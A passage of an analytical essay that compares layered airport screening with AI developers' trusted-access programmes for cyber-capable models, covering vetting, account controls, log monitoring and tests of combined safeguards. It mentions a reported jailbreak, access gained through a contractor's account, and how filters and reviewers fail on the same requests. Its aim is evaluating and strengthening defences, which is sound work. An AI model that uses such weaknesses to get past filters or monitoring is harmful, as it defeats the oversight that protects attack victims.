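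In RAND's example, a programme repeats a $100 background check two or three times a year, at a cost of about $250 per member. Covering the 10 to 17 million travellers who make half of all trips would cost $2.5 billion to $4.3 billion a year. Travellers surveyed at Pittsburgh airport were willing to pay an average of $37 a year for membership, so passing on the full cost would drive many away. An AI developer with 5,000 members would pay $1.25 million a year, but $250 per member is small compared with the $10,000 that access might be worth to each of them. Reviewers' time is a more serious limit, since Anthropic's Red Team decisions already run late.

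Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme rules set an interval for re-vetting members. When Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing, it moved existing members to Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models, so their access to those models relies on approval granted under the earlier scheme.

Even frequent vetting would be too slow on its own, because a member can misuse a model within hours of deciding to. The developer also needs account controls and a way to see what members do with the model.

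### Controls on accounts

Each control in the table addresses a different failure.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention and human review | Misuse that shows only across many requests | Required by default, with exemptions | Depends on the customer's data terms |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Stolen passwords and login codes | Two higher tiers now; Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | Security key for individual Daybreak Blue members |
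| Single sign-on through the employer | Former staff who keep a login | Specialized Access | Daybreak Red |
| Short-lived or no API keys | Stolen keys | Seven-day limit in Defense Access until 15 December, then no keys | Keys work only for their own project |
| Seat limits | Too many people who could leak or misuse access | 75 or 25 in the higher tiers | No limit stated |
| Network allowlist | Stolen credentials used from elsewhere | None stated for incoming requests | Default for GPT-6 Cyber's API |
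| Access off by default | Staff who get access they don't need | Administrator assigns it on most products | Administrator must enable it |
| Ban on resale | Strangers behind an approved account | Serving customers requires separate approval | No resale, proxying or embedding |

A fake login page can capture a password and a six-digit code and pass both to the real site. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, prevent this because the key responds only to the genuine site.

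If API keys expire after seven days, a key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average. Under that limit, the thieves who used one victim's key for three weeks would have had to steal replacements. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys in Defense Access. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and receives a temporary credential. Its rules for the higher tiers are inconsistent, because the application list includes replacing keys every seven days, while the setup instructions require keys to be turned off.

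Anthropic counts every administrator towards an organisation's seat limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their trusted access until it is back within the limit. This gives administrators a reason to remove people who have left the team.

GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds further requirements. The organisation must enforce single sign-on, and by default the API accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Someone who steals an API key can't use it directly from another address, but an intruder who controls a computer inside the company's network still can.

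None of these controls stops an approved employee from misusing the model on an approved computer. To enforce the ban on resale, the developer also needs records that show when one account is serving many strangers.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Security firms have good reasons to want developers to keep no records of their conversations with a model. A penetration tester's conversations may contain a client's source code, a map of the client's network and a list of unpatched flaws. A copy on the developer's servers gives thieves another place to steal this information from, and the tester's contract may forbid sharing it at all.

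But some misuse is visible only across a sequence of requests. Scanning one company's server looks like an ordinary test, while scanning the servers of 50 unrelated companies in one night may not. An automated filter can examine each request as it arrives without storing it for long. But if a victim reports an attack a month later and the requests are gone, the developer can't find out which member was responsible.

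Besides retaining data, Anthropic requires by default that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this review, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there.

Anthropic currently uses these exemptions as a compromise. An organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work. This protects the organisation's secrets, but if someone steals one of its accounts, Anthropic has less evidence to investigate with.

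Anthropic plans a second compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was not yet generally available in early December 2026. Eligible organisations would keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the harm from a breach at Anthropic. How much misuse Anthropic would catch depends on whether it can search the records promptly and whether a malicious customer can delete them first.

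Approval for Daybreak doesn't automatically give OpenAI's customers zero data retention. API projects that have zero retention generally need a further system, Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Unlike Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, this system is already in use, since when a request fails, OpenAI tells the customer to check that they have set it up. The onboarding guide doesn't explain how the system works, who sees customers' data, or what kinds of misuse it can detect.

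### Choosing whose work to review

Even with full records, staff can read only a fraction of them. They could choose users to review at random or concentrate on those who seem riskiest. William Press derives a rule between these two approaches in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*.

Suppose one person in a group is malicious, and *p*ⱼ is the probability that it is person *j*. Each review picks person *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, regardless of whom earlier reviews picked. If *j* is the malicious one, finding them takes 1/*q*ⱼ reviews on average. The expected number over the whole group is therefore

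Σ *p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ

The sum is smallest when *q*ⱼ is proportional to √*p*ⱼ, given that the *q*s must add up to 1. Someone nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should therefore get three times as many screenings, as Scientific American's *Face Value* explains.

Suppose 1,000 members include one who is malicious, and each of 100 members is nine times as likely to be that person as any of the other 900. The malicious member is then equally likely to be in either group.

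| How reviewers choose | Average reviews if the malicious member is higher-risk | If lower-risk | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally likely | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk (9 to 1) | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk (3 to 1) | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Each member once, riskiest first | 50.5 | 550.5 | 300.5 |

Choosing members for review in proportion to their risk does no better than choosing them at random, because reviewers keep returning to the same innocent high-risk members. Choosing in proportion to the square root of risk takes a fifth less work than either method.

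The last row shows how much the rule depends on reviewers not remembering whom they have checked. That assumption is reasonable for an airport that picks passengers separately at each checkpoint, but a developer can keep a list of the members it has reviewed. For a single round of reviews, it should work through the members from highest risk to lowest. It then needs to repeat the reviews, because a member who was harmless in March may no longer be harmless in June.

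The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise misuse when they see it. If they recognise it with probability *s*ⱼ, the best *q*ⱼ is proportional to √(*p*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ). If reviewers recognise only a quarter of the misuse they see from penetration testers, because it resembles the testers' normal work, they should sample testers twice as often as they would if they recognised all of it.

The rule also assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that attackers do not respond to it, and these assumptions are harder to satisfy. In the example, an attacker who can pass as a lower-risk member is detected after an average of 1,200 reviews under the square-root rule, compared with 1,000 under random choice. If attackers can easily change groups, the developer should move closer to equal sampling.

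Random reviews also help a developer estimate how common misuse is. If staff review 300 randomly chosen members and find no misuse, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of members are misusing the model in ways reviewers would recognise. Reviews of suspicious members can't provide that estimate, because those members aren't typical.

### Watching passengers' behaviour

Airports have tried to detect bad intentions by watching people. In the TSA's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, pairs of officers watched the queue and gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who scored above a threshold were searched and asked casual questions, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if a passenger scored higher still or if they discovered something such as a forged document.

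The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little evidence that this worked. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) put spending on SPOT at about $900 million since 2007. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people judging deception from behaviour were right 54% of the time, about the same as chance or slightly better. Officers referred passengers for searches at significantly different rates across airports, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said some of the signs were subjective.

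In a Department of Homeland Security study, SPOT identified more high-risk passengers than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, and some didn't follow the random procedure. At one airport, they called out whatever numbers came to mind. GAO considered the result inconclusive. It also described research on a similar programme abroad, where passengers selected for their behaviour initially seemed more likely to need further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar appearance, which suggested that the officers had been profiling people by how they looked.

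At 49 airports over two years, SPOT officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. There was one arrest for every 167 referrals, or about 36 hours of extra screening per arrest. The recorded reasons for arrest included forged documents, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared cash. Terrorists are so rare that even a useful programme might not catch one in two years. But the TSA rarely learned how later investigations ended, so it couldn't tell which signs had been useful.

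The department disputed GAO's analysis and rejected its recommendation to limit funding. The TSA later revised its list of signs, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 on the new list.

For its Quiet Skies programme, the TSA wrote rules based on current intelligence and applied them to travel data to pick out passengers who were on no watchlist. These passengers received enhanced screening on domestic and outbound flights, and in 2018 air marshals also observed them at airports and on board. According to The Points Guy, the marshals' checklist of behaviours included touching one's face and going to the bathroom.

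GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the TSA had no comprehensive measure of whether its screening rules worked. Its one method was to count Quiet Skies passengers whom the government later added to its watchlist, which left out 93% of the rules. A year later, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that the TSA could not be sure Quiet Skies improved security (DHS OIG, 2020). The audit also found that the TSA had kept monitoring some passengers after it no longer considered them a risk (AviationPros, *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds*).

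Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), she said it cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist and had become a political weapon. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the claim of political misuse a lie the same day. Even if the programme caught no terrorists, it may have deterred some. The TSA began using a new measure of effectiveness in 2020 but planned to report the results to its own intelligence leadership, so the public has little evidence of whether the programme worked.

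### Why logs may be better evidence

A passenger's demeanour is evidence of an emotion, and the officer has to guess the intention behind it. A nervous passenger may be carrying a bomb or may be late for a funeral. A log of a model's use records actions, such as which server a member attacked and what they copied from it, and a reviewer can compare those actions with the systems the client agreed to have tested.

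Logs also avoid some of the practical problems that GAO found with SPOT. Two reviewers can read the same log separately, so a developer can measure how often they agree. If a victim later reports a break-in, staff can recheck the log for signs they missed. Anthropic discovered the Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025 through a pattern of sustained activity, but one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

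The advantage is smaller when a member lies about having permission for an attack, because authorised and criminal attacks can leave almost identical logs. Reviewers may then rely instead on clues such as the member's country or the size of their firm, much as the officers abroad apparently relied on appearance.

A developer could test whether logs are better by mixing records of confirmed misuse with records of legitimate work of the same kind. Reviewers shouldn't know which is which, or whether a filter or a random draw selected each record. The test should exclude cases used to choose the warning signs. Confirmed cases are scarce, so the developer would probably have to stage some. It would need a fair number, because even if reviewers caught 24 of 30, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The developer would also have to report how many legitimate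 members the reviewers flagged, because reviewers could catch every attacker by flagging everyone.

### Withdrawing access

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove members who serve customers without approval. Narrowing access is a useful option because suspicious activity in a log is rarely strong evidence of misuse.

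Suppose 1 in 1,000 members is malicious, and a certain pattern is 50 times as likely to appear in a malicious member's log as in a legitimate member's. A member who shows the pattern then has about a 4.8% chance of being malicious. If letting a malicious member continue would cause $1 million of harm, and a two-day pause costs a legitimate member $1,000, the cost rule justifies a pause when the probability is above about 0.1%. If permanent removal would cost a legitimate member $100,000, the rule justifies removal only when the probability is above about 9%. The developer should therefore pause the account and have someone investigate, but not yet remove the member.

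About 95% of paused members will be innocent, so investigations have to be quick and members need a way to explain their activity. A contract or a client's written permission may resolve a case in an hour. Without such a process, members have reason to fear losing the tool in the middle of a job, as happened to the OpenAI users who lost Daybreak Blue in August.

The employer can often act before the developer does. With single sign-on, it can disable a departing tester's login in one place, but it also has to replace any API key that the tester could have copied. OpenAI tells administrators to allow up to about 15 minutes for changes to an API project to take effect.

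Revoking a member's access doesn't remove exploits the member has already saved. If the developer kept the logs, it can at least work out which flaws the member found and warn the owners of the affected systems.

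## Testing whether the layers work together

Suppose a developer checks applications, filters requests and reviews members' logs, and each of these checks misses 20% of attackers. If the checks fail independently, the chance that an attacker gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If two of the checks rely on the same verified identity, so that anyone who fools one also fools the other, they work as a single check. An attacker then gets through 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. That is five times as often as if all the checks were independent, even though each check still catches 80% of attackers when tested alone.

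Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. If each misses a share *m* of attackers, the chance that both miss the same attacker is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks that always fail together. In the example, a correlation of only 0.25 between two of the checks doubles the overall miss rate to 1.6%.

Checks can also fail together because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose each check misses 5% of amateurs and 35% of professionals, and half of all attackers are professionals. Each check still misses 20% of attackers on average, but 2.15% now get past all three, and nearly all of those are professionals.

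The rule for combining the checks matters too. The European Commission's *Multi-layered security screening* summarises research that found adding layers can improve security, depending on the layers' relative strengths and how the screener combines their results. The table shows the effect of the rule for three independent checks, each of which misses 20% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate users.

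| Rule | Attackers missed | Legitimate users blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check only | 20% | 5% |
| Block if any of the three flags the user | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Block if at least two do | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Block only if all three do | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring two flags catches more attackers than a single check and produces fewer mistaken flags. Requiring all three is much worse at catching attackers, even though it uses more layers. A second filter has the same weakness if it is applied only to what the first one flags and is used to clear mistaken flags, because it can't catch anything the first filter missed.

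### Where AI safeguards can fail together

The safeguards of a trusted-access programme look varied, but several depend on the same people, systems or information.

| Shared dependency | Safeguards that rely on it | What could defeat them together |
|---|---|---|
| The member organisation's honesty | Background checks, the choice of team members, approval of each test, explanations after a flag | A front company or a complicit employer |
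| The user's description of the job | Trained refusals, filters, human review | A false claim that a system's owner has agreed |
| Similar language models | Trained refusals, some filters, automated grading of tests | A request that the models misjudge in the same way |
| Stored records | Detection of patterns over time, investigations, warnings to victims | Missing or deleted records |
| The employer's login system | Single sign-on, removal of former staff | An intruder who controls an administrator's account |

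If a developer mistakenly approves a front company, that company then decides who joins the team, vouches for their backgrounds and supplies the contract that explains any suspicious activity. The developer may count the approval and these three checks as four safeguards, but all four depend on its original judgement of the company.

Approval also directly weakens the next layer, since members face fewer safeguards. Suppose the application check misses 20% of attackers, the members' filter misses 60% of those who get in, and log reviews miss 20% of those the filter missed. An attacker who applies then has a 2.4% chance of getting through as a member. Using the public filter's 20% miss rate instead of the members' 60% would give 0.8%, which is too low by a factor of three. Neither figure includes rejected applicants who go on to misuse the public model.

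A developer can reduce this overlap by getting information from a source that the applicant doesn't control. For example, it could ask a system's owner directly whether they authorized a test. Checking every job this way would be slow, but checking a random sample or the most dangerous requests would be practical.

### A model of 18 airport layers

Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, tried to estimate how well a whole system of security layers works. They modelled a terrorist organisation determined to bring down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. Of the 21 layers on the TSA's list, they kept the 16 that could stop such an attack. They also included the chance that the attack would fail because the bomb was defective or the aircraft survived the explosion.

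If layer *i* stops the attack with probability *d*ᵢ, and the layers are independent, the overall chance of stopping it is

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *d*₁₈)

The table shows some of their inputs, and how many percentage points the overall figure would lose without each layer.

| Layer | Chance of stopping the attack | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 15% | 1.2 points |
| FBI, police and tip-offs | 25% | 2.3 |
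| No-fly list and passenger pre-screening | 5% | 0.37 |
| Behaviour detection officers | 1% | 0.07 |
| Checkpoint screening and document checks | 30% and 5% | 3.5 |
| Resistance by passengers and cabin crew | 25% and 5% | 2.8 |
| Air marshals | 5% if aboard, on 20% of flights | 0.07 |
| Defective bomb | 35% | 3.7 |
| Aircraft survives | 50% | 6.9 |

Together the 18 layers stop 93.1% of attacks. By the same formula, the 16 security layers alone would stop about 79%. The rest comes from the last two rows, which are the chances that the bomb is faulty or that the aircraft withstands the explosion.

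Stewart and Mueller get a figure above 98% only after adding estimates of how many attackers each layer deters. Deterrence is even harder to measure than detection, because attackers who give up rarely explain why. The 93.1% figure is therefore better for judging how the layers perform against someone who does attack.

Both figures rest heavily on judgement because there is little data on how often the layers work. The researchers instead used a scale that converts phrases into numbers, such as 25% for "probably not" and 50% for "chances about even". They put checkpoint screening at 30%, while a former chief risk officer of the TSA put it at 75% to 85%.

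They also varied their inputs and concluded that the result is robust. But halving the rates for all the layers before boarding lowers the overall figure from 93.1% to 85.6%, which more than doubles the attacker's chance of success, from 6.9% to 14.4%.

Stewart and Mueller estimate that if half of all passengers use PreCheck, the checkpoint's chance of stopping an attack rises from 25% to 30%, which adds only 0.5 points to the overall figure. They assume that lighter screening for low-risk passengers lets officers examine the others more closely.

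In practice, the TSA used at least some of the gain to save money. Stewart and Mueller note that PreCheck's efficiencies reduced the number of screeners by more than 1,500 and cut costs by $110 million in the 2016 financial year. Those screeners were no longer available to give other passengers the extra screening that RAND's trusted traveller model requires. PreCheck may still have been worthwhile, since it also saved travellers a lot of time, but the 0.5-point improvement is based on an assumption about how the TSA used its staff and was not measured.

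### What the independence assumption hides

Stewart and Mueller accept that some layers may affect one another. For instance, passengers who know an air marshal is aboard may be less willing to tackle a bomber themselves. But Stewart and Mueller think most layers are independent, and argue that any dependence would matter little because doubling or halving the rates barely changes the result.

That argument accounts better for errors in individual rates than for several layers failing at once. In one of their scenarios, terrorists trick an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb. Intelligence, police work and the no-fly list may then all fail, and the overall figure drops to 88.6%. In another, an airport employee hands over the bomb beyond the checkpoint, as happened in Somalia in 2016. The checkpoint and several nearby layers then fail together, and the figure is 88.3%.

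A plot could combine the two weaknesses. If the carrier were unknown to the authorities and had help from an airport employee, the plot would succeed about 18% of the time by the same formula, more than two and a half times the main estimate.

Both weaknesses are realistic. Roth (2015), then the Homeland Security inspector general, told a House committee in *TSA* that 17 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 were unknown to the intelligence community. Al Qaeda recruited many of them for that reason. Roth's auditors also compared more than 900,000 airport workers with an intelligence database and found 73 who had terrorism-related codes and active credentials. The TSA had missed them partly because other agencies' rules kept it from receiving all the codes.

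The vetting of airport workers was still failing in 2026. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the TSA failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. In some cases the background check worked but nobody acted on the result, so workers kept active badges for months despite notices that disqualified them.

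### Why a lack of attacks proves little

Stewart and Mueller note that nobody has successfully attacked a US airliner since 2001, which fits their low estimate of the risk. However, they also report that nobody has tried to bomb an airliner within the United States for several decades. If nobody tries to take a bomb through a checkpoint, it will have no failures on record whether it would catch 99% of bombs or 1%.

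Even by their own figures, the record proves little. They assume 0.15 attempts a year by attackers whom security doesn't deter, or 2.4 attempts over the 16 years from 2002 to 2017. If attempts occur at random, a system that stops 93.1% of them has about an 85% chance of going 16 years without a successful attack. A system that stops only half has a 30% chance. A clean record is therefore less than three times as likely with the better system as with the weaker one.

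If attempts instead occur once every 30 years, which is their estimate from the longer historical record, the chances are 96% and 77%, so the record hardly distinguishes the two systems. Attempts may be so rare because of security, but a lack of terrorists who want to attack airliners would produce the same record.

For AI misuse, a clean record is even weaker evidence. Everyone learns about the bombing of an airliner, but a company that suffers a break-in may never discover which model the attacker used, or that the break-in happened at all. The strength of Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models therefore depends on how much such activity Anthropic would have noticed.

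### Testing layers one at a time

Because real attacks are rare, screeners have to create their own tests. The TSA's Managed Inclusion programme shows what can go wrong when they only test each layer separately. The TSA introduced it in November 2012 to fill the faster PreCheck lanes when few members were travelling. It used a device, typically an iPad, to select ordinary passengers at random for those lanes.

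These passengers had not gone through PreCheck's vetting, so the TSA added other layers. Behaviour detection officers watched the queue, and the TSA used either dogs or swabs of passengers' hands to check for traces of explosives. The metal detector also randomly selected some passengers for a further search.

The TSA tested these layers separately and concluded that each was effective. In December 2014, GAO reported that the TSA had not tested the process as a whole, although a TSA office had recommended this in January 2013. The TSA expected to start testing in autumn 2014 and take 12 to 18 months, but couldn't show GAO a plan for how or where it would run the tests.

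Testing each layer separately would not have shown whether the layers were in place on an ordinary day. GAO found that, in early 2014, airports did not always swab passengers as the TSA required. Roth later told Congress that the layers meant to make up for the missing risk assessment were often absent. By November 2015, the TSA had stopped using one form of Managed Inclusion.

DHS OIG's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) describes another traveller who reached the PreCheck lane, in June 2014. This traveller was a former member of a domestic terrorist group with convictions for murder and offences involving explosives. The traveller had never applied to PreCheck, and the TSA would have refused an application because of those convictions, but automated rules in the Secure Flight system had marked the traveller's boarding pass for lighter screening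 on that trip.

An officer at the checkpoint recognised the traveller from news coverage but didn't feel able to overrule the boarding pass. The officer told a supervisor, who said to take no further action. Three safeguards therefore failed to work together. The application check would have caught the traveller but was never used, the automated rules produced the opposite result, and the officer who spotted the mistake couldn't correct it.

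The TSA defended its rules by pointing out that the traveller wasn't on a terrorist watchlist. The inspector general replied that people who aren't on a watchlist aren't necessarily low risk, which is why PreCheck has its own list of disqualifying crimes. The case violated the programme's logic but was not an attack, and a single case can't establish an error rate. Still, no test of the application process could have found it.

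An AI developer should likewise list every route to a restricted model, including customer transfers from an earlier programme, products built on the model, and contractors' accounts. Forum members reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's account.

### Undercover tests of whole checkpoints

In 2015, Homeland Security's auditors posed as passengers to test each checkpoint as one system, running multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes. According to Roth, the auditors had no special knowledge or training, and the results were poor at every airport. Equipment, procedures and people all failed, and the team found "layers of security simply missing".

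The department doesn't publish the detailed results. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), the unclassified summary, omits even the number of tests. The best-known figure comes from officials who told ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. If that is correct and the tests were a fair sample, the checkpoints probably detected between 1% and 12% of the items, far below the 30% in Stewart and Mueller's model.

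In one of those tests, a metal detector's alarm went off, but the officer who then patted down the tester missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back. The detector would have passed a test of the alarm alone.

The leaked result would change Stewart and Mueller's overall estimate only slightly. When they cut the checkpoint's detection rate to 5%, the system still stops 90.6% of attacks, because other layers and luck account for most of the total. But the attacker's chance of success rises by about a third, and nobody has tested most of the other layers in the same way.

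*Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017) also found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and made eight recommendations. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said that the failure rate was more than half and that 80% was "in the ballpark". That may be an improvement on 2015, but the public can't tell without knowing whether the tests were equally hard.

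A round of tests in 2025 reportedly found that a change to one layer had exposed a weakness in another. In July, the department began letting passengers keep their shoes on. The inspector general's tests found that some body scanners couldn't scan shoes, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The earlier rule had made up for that limitation by sending shoes through a separate X-ray machine.

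The inspector general sent an urgent warning in August 2025, but the department restricted a key finding to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the 13 did not include the TSA's leaders, who would have had to fix the problem. The final report came out in November, and by March 2026 the inspector general had received no formal response. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, had testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general said he had received no evidence of this.

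### How a test can flatter the system

The TSA also runs its own undercover tests, and the results vary with who runs them. In 2019, GAO compared tests by airport staff with tests by headquarters teams that used the same scenarios. It analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 financial year and 3,600 from the first half of the 2018 financial year. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams consistently recorded lower detection rates, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results.

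GAO found some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Local teams also built their own test items, so some may have been easier to find than others.

Another TSA office, Inspection, had developed better methods. It chose airports at random, didn't tell the local director until just before a test began, and tested several checkpoints at once so that staff couldn't warn each other. It decided in advance which results to exclude and reported confidence intervals with its detection rates.

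Even well-run tests can leave out the most relevant threats. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 ways to attack through the expedited lanes. In 2017, only one of the 30 scenarios that the agency's Security Operations office tested involved a PreCheck lane.

Good tests also don't guarantee that weaknesses get fixed. After 2015, Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them through that process. In some cases the TSA took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

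### When layers interfere with each other

A new layer can add nothing because it fails along with another, but it can also make the existing layers worse. In RAND's example, going through a checkpoint agitates passengers, which makes it harder for officers to spot the agitation of somebody with a bomb. Two layers together may then provide less security than they would separately.

Reason's *RAND Does What the TSA Won't* quotes other examples from the same research. Screeners who trust a new body scanner may search less carefully. A machine that produces many false alarms takes staff time away from other layers. The researchers didn't measure how often these effects occur, so the examples are a reason to test layers together, not proof that extra layers do harm.

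Each has a plausible equivalent in AI. A reviewer who knows that a penetration tester has passed a strict identity check may dismiss suspicious activity too quickly. A filter with many false positives can fill the review queue. It can also make repeated rephrasing a less useful warning sign, because defenders who keep getting blocked by mistake will rephrase their requests, as will attackers trying to get around the filter.

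A developer can test for the first problem by giving reviewers the same log with and without the member's verified status. If reviewers miss more misuse when they can see the status, the developer could hide it until they have recorded a first judgement.

Layers can also strengthen each other. A list of authorised targets makes a member's log far more informative, and log reviews can expose a front company that the application check missed.

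### What tests of AI safeguards have covered

Most published tests of cyber-capable models examine one or two layers. The table sorts several tests from 2026 by the safeguards that were in place and being tested.

| Test | Trained refusals | Filters | Application check | Monitoring of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy cyber range | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's malicious and permitted prompts for Claude Code | Yes | No | No | No |
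| Anthropic's comparison of the Fable and Opus filters | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's retest of the jailbreak that Amazon reported | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's completion rates for advanced attack techniques | Yes | Yes | No | No |

AISI's test, which ran with the cyber safeguards disabled, shows how much damage their failure could allow, but not how likely that failure is.

Anthropic's Claude Code test measures the refusal rate less precisely than a test of 610 unrelated prompts would, because it ran 61 malicious prompts ten times each. Mythos 5 refused 90.7% of the 610 attempts. If each attempt had used an unrelated prompt, the true refusal rate would probably be between 88% and 93%. But repeating a prompt reveals little about how the model would respond to different ones. If all ten attempts at a prompt always had the same result, the test would in effect have only 61 trials,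 and the range would be roughly 80% to 95%.

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June shows that outsiders can discover gaps a developer has missed. However, one successful technique isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. The new filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but this doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI's completion rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are rare evidence of how two layers work together. Adding the filters lowered the rate only from 2.0% to 1.5%, so they seem to have stopped about a quarter of the requests that got past the model's training. The filters may tend to miss the same requests as the training, or they may be weak against such requests whether or not the training stops them. The half-point difference could also be partly chance.

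OpenAI could distinguish the first two explanations by sending the same requests to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which rarely refuses, with the filters on. If the filters stopped 80% of those requests but only 25% of the ones that got past Sol's training, the two layers would tend to fail on the same requests.

None of these tests began with an application. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a test of the whole process, in which someone applies under false pretences, gains access, tries to misuse the model and continues until the developer notices. The companies may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't use private results to judge the programmes.

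### A test programme for developers

A developer could start with mock applications. An independent team would submit them with senior management's permission, using consenting people and companies set up for the purpose, and the reviewers wouldn't know which applications were tests. The applicants should include every type of false applicant as well as honest defenders with little documented history, so that the test counts both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections.

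Next, authorised testers would attempt scripted misuse from accounts in each tier. They would attack only systems the developer owns, to avoid harming anyone. The script should include a stolen account, a malicious employee and a front company, because each gets past different safeguards.

To find out whether layers fail on the same trials, the developer has to let a trial continue after one layer has caught it. If the filter blocks a request, the team should record the result and then pass a copy of the activity to the log reviewers as though the filter had allowed it. Otherwise the reviewers see only what the filter missed, and the team can't tell whether they would have caught what it blocked.

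Suppose the developer runs 200 such trials, and the filter and the reviewers each miss 40. If their failures were independent, they would both miss about 8 trials. If they both miss 25, the correlation between their failures is about 0.53. Adding an independent application check that also misses 20% would leave an overall miss rate of 2.5%, compared with 0.8% if all three layers failed independently.

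Staged cases can't represent every attacker, so the developer should also fully investigate a random sample of real approvals. Investigators could contact clients named in the applications, trace who owns each company and check who is using its accounts.

The team should also test whether access is removed when it should be. It could send a disqualifying notice about a test account and measure how long the account and any keys it has created keep working. The airport workers who kept their badges for months show that a correct decision to remove access may not take effect promptly.

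The number of trials limits what any of these tests can prove. If a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n*. No failures in 100 trials therefore still allows a failure rate of nearly 3%. To support a claim that no more than 0.8% of attackers get through, a developer would need 373 trials of the whole chain without a single failure. With one failure, it would need about 590.

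Testing the whole chain is slow and expensive because each trial may need a company, a plausible history and weeks of waiting. A sensible compromise is to run many tests of each layer and fewer of the whole chain. If the whole chain fails much more often than the layers' separate failure rates predict, the layers probably depend on each other, or somebody has left one out.

The developer should publish each tier's error rates, for both wrongly rejected defenders and admitted attackers, with the number of trials, the date and who ran them. The strongest objection is that a high miss rate might encourage attackers, and the TSA has similar reasons for secrecy. A developer can reduce that risk by withholding the methods and delaying publication until it has fixed the problem. But it should set a deadline for the fix and immediately give the full results to the staff responsible for the fix.

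A published rate also goes out of date when the developer changes the system it tested, for example by releasing a new model, loosening a filter or adding a cloud provider. The developer should then repeat at least the complete trials. The airport scanners that couldn't scan shoes became a serious weakness when passengers stopped taking their shoes off, although nobody had changed the scanners.
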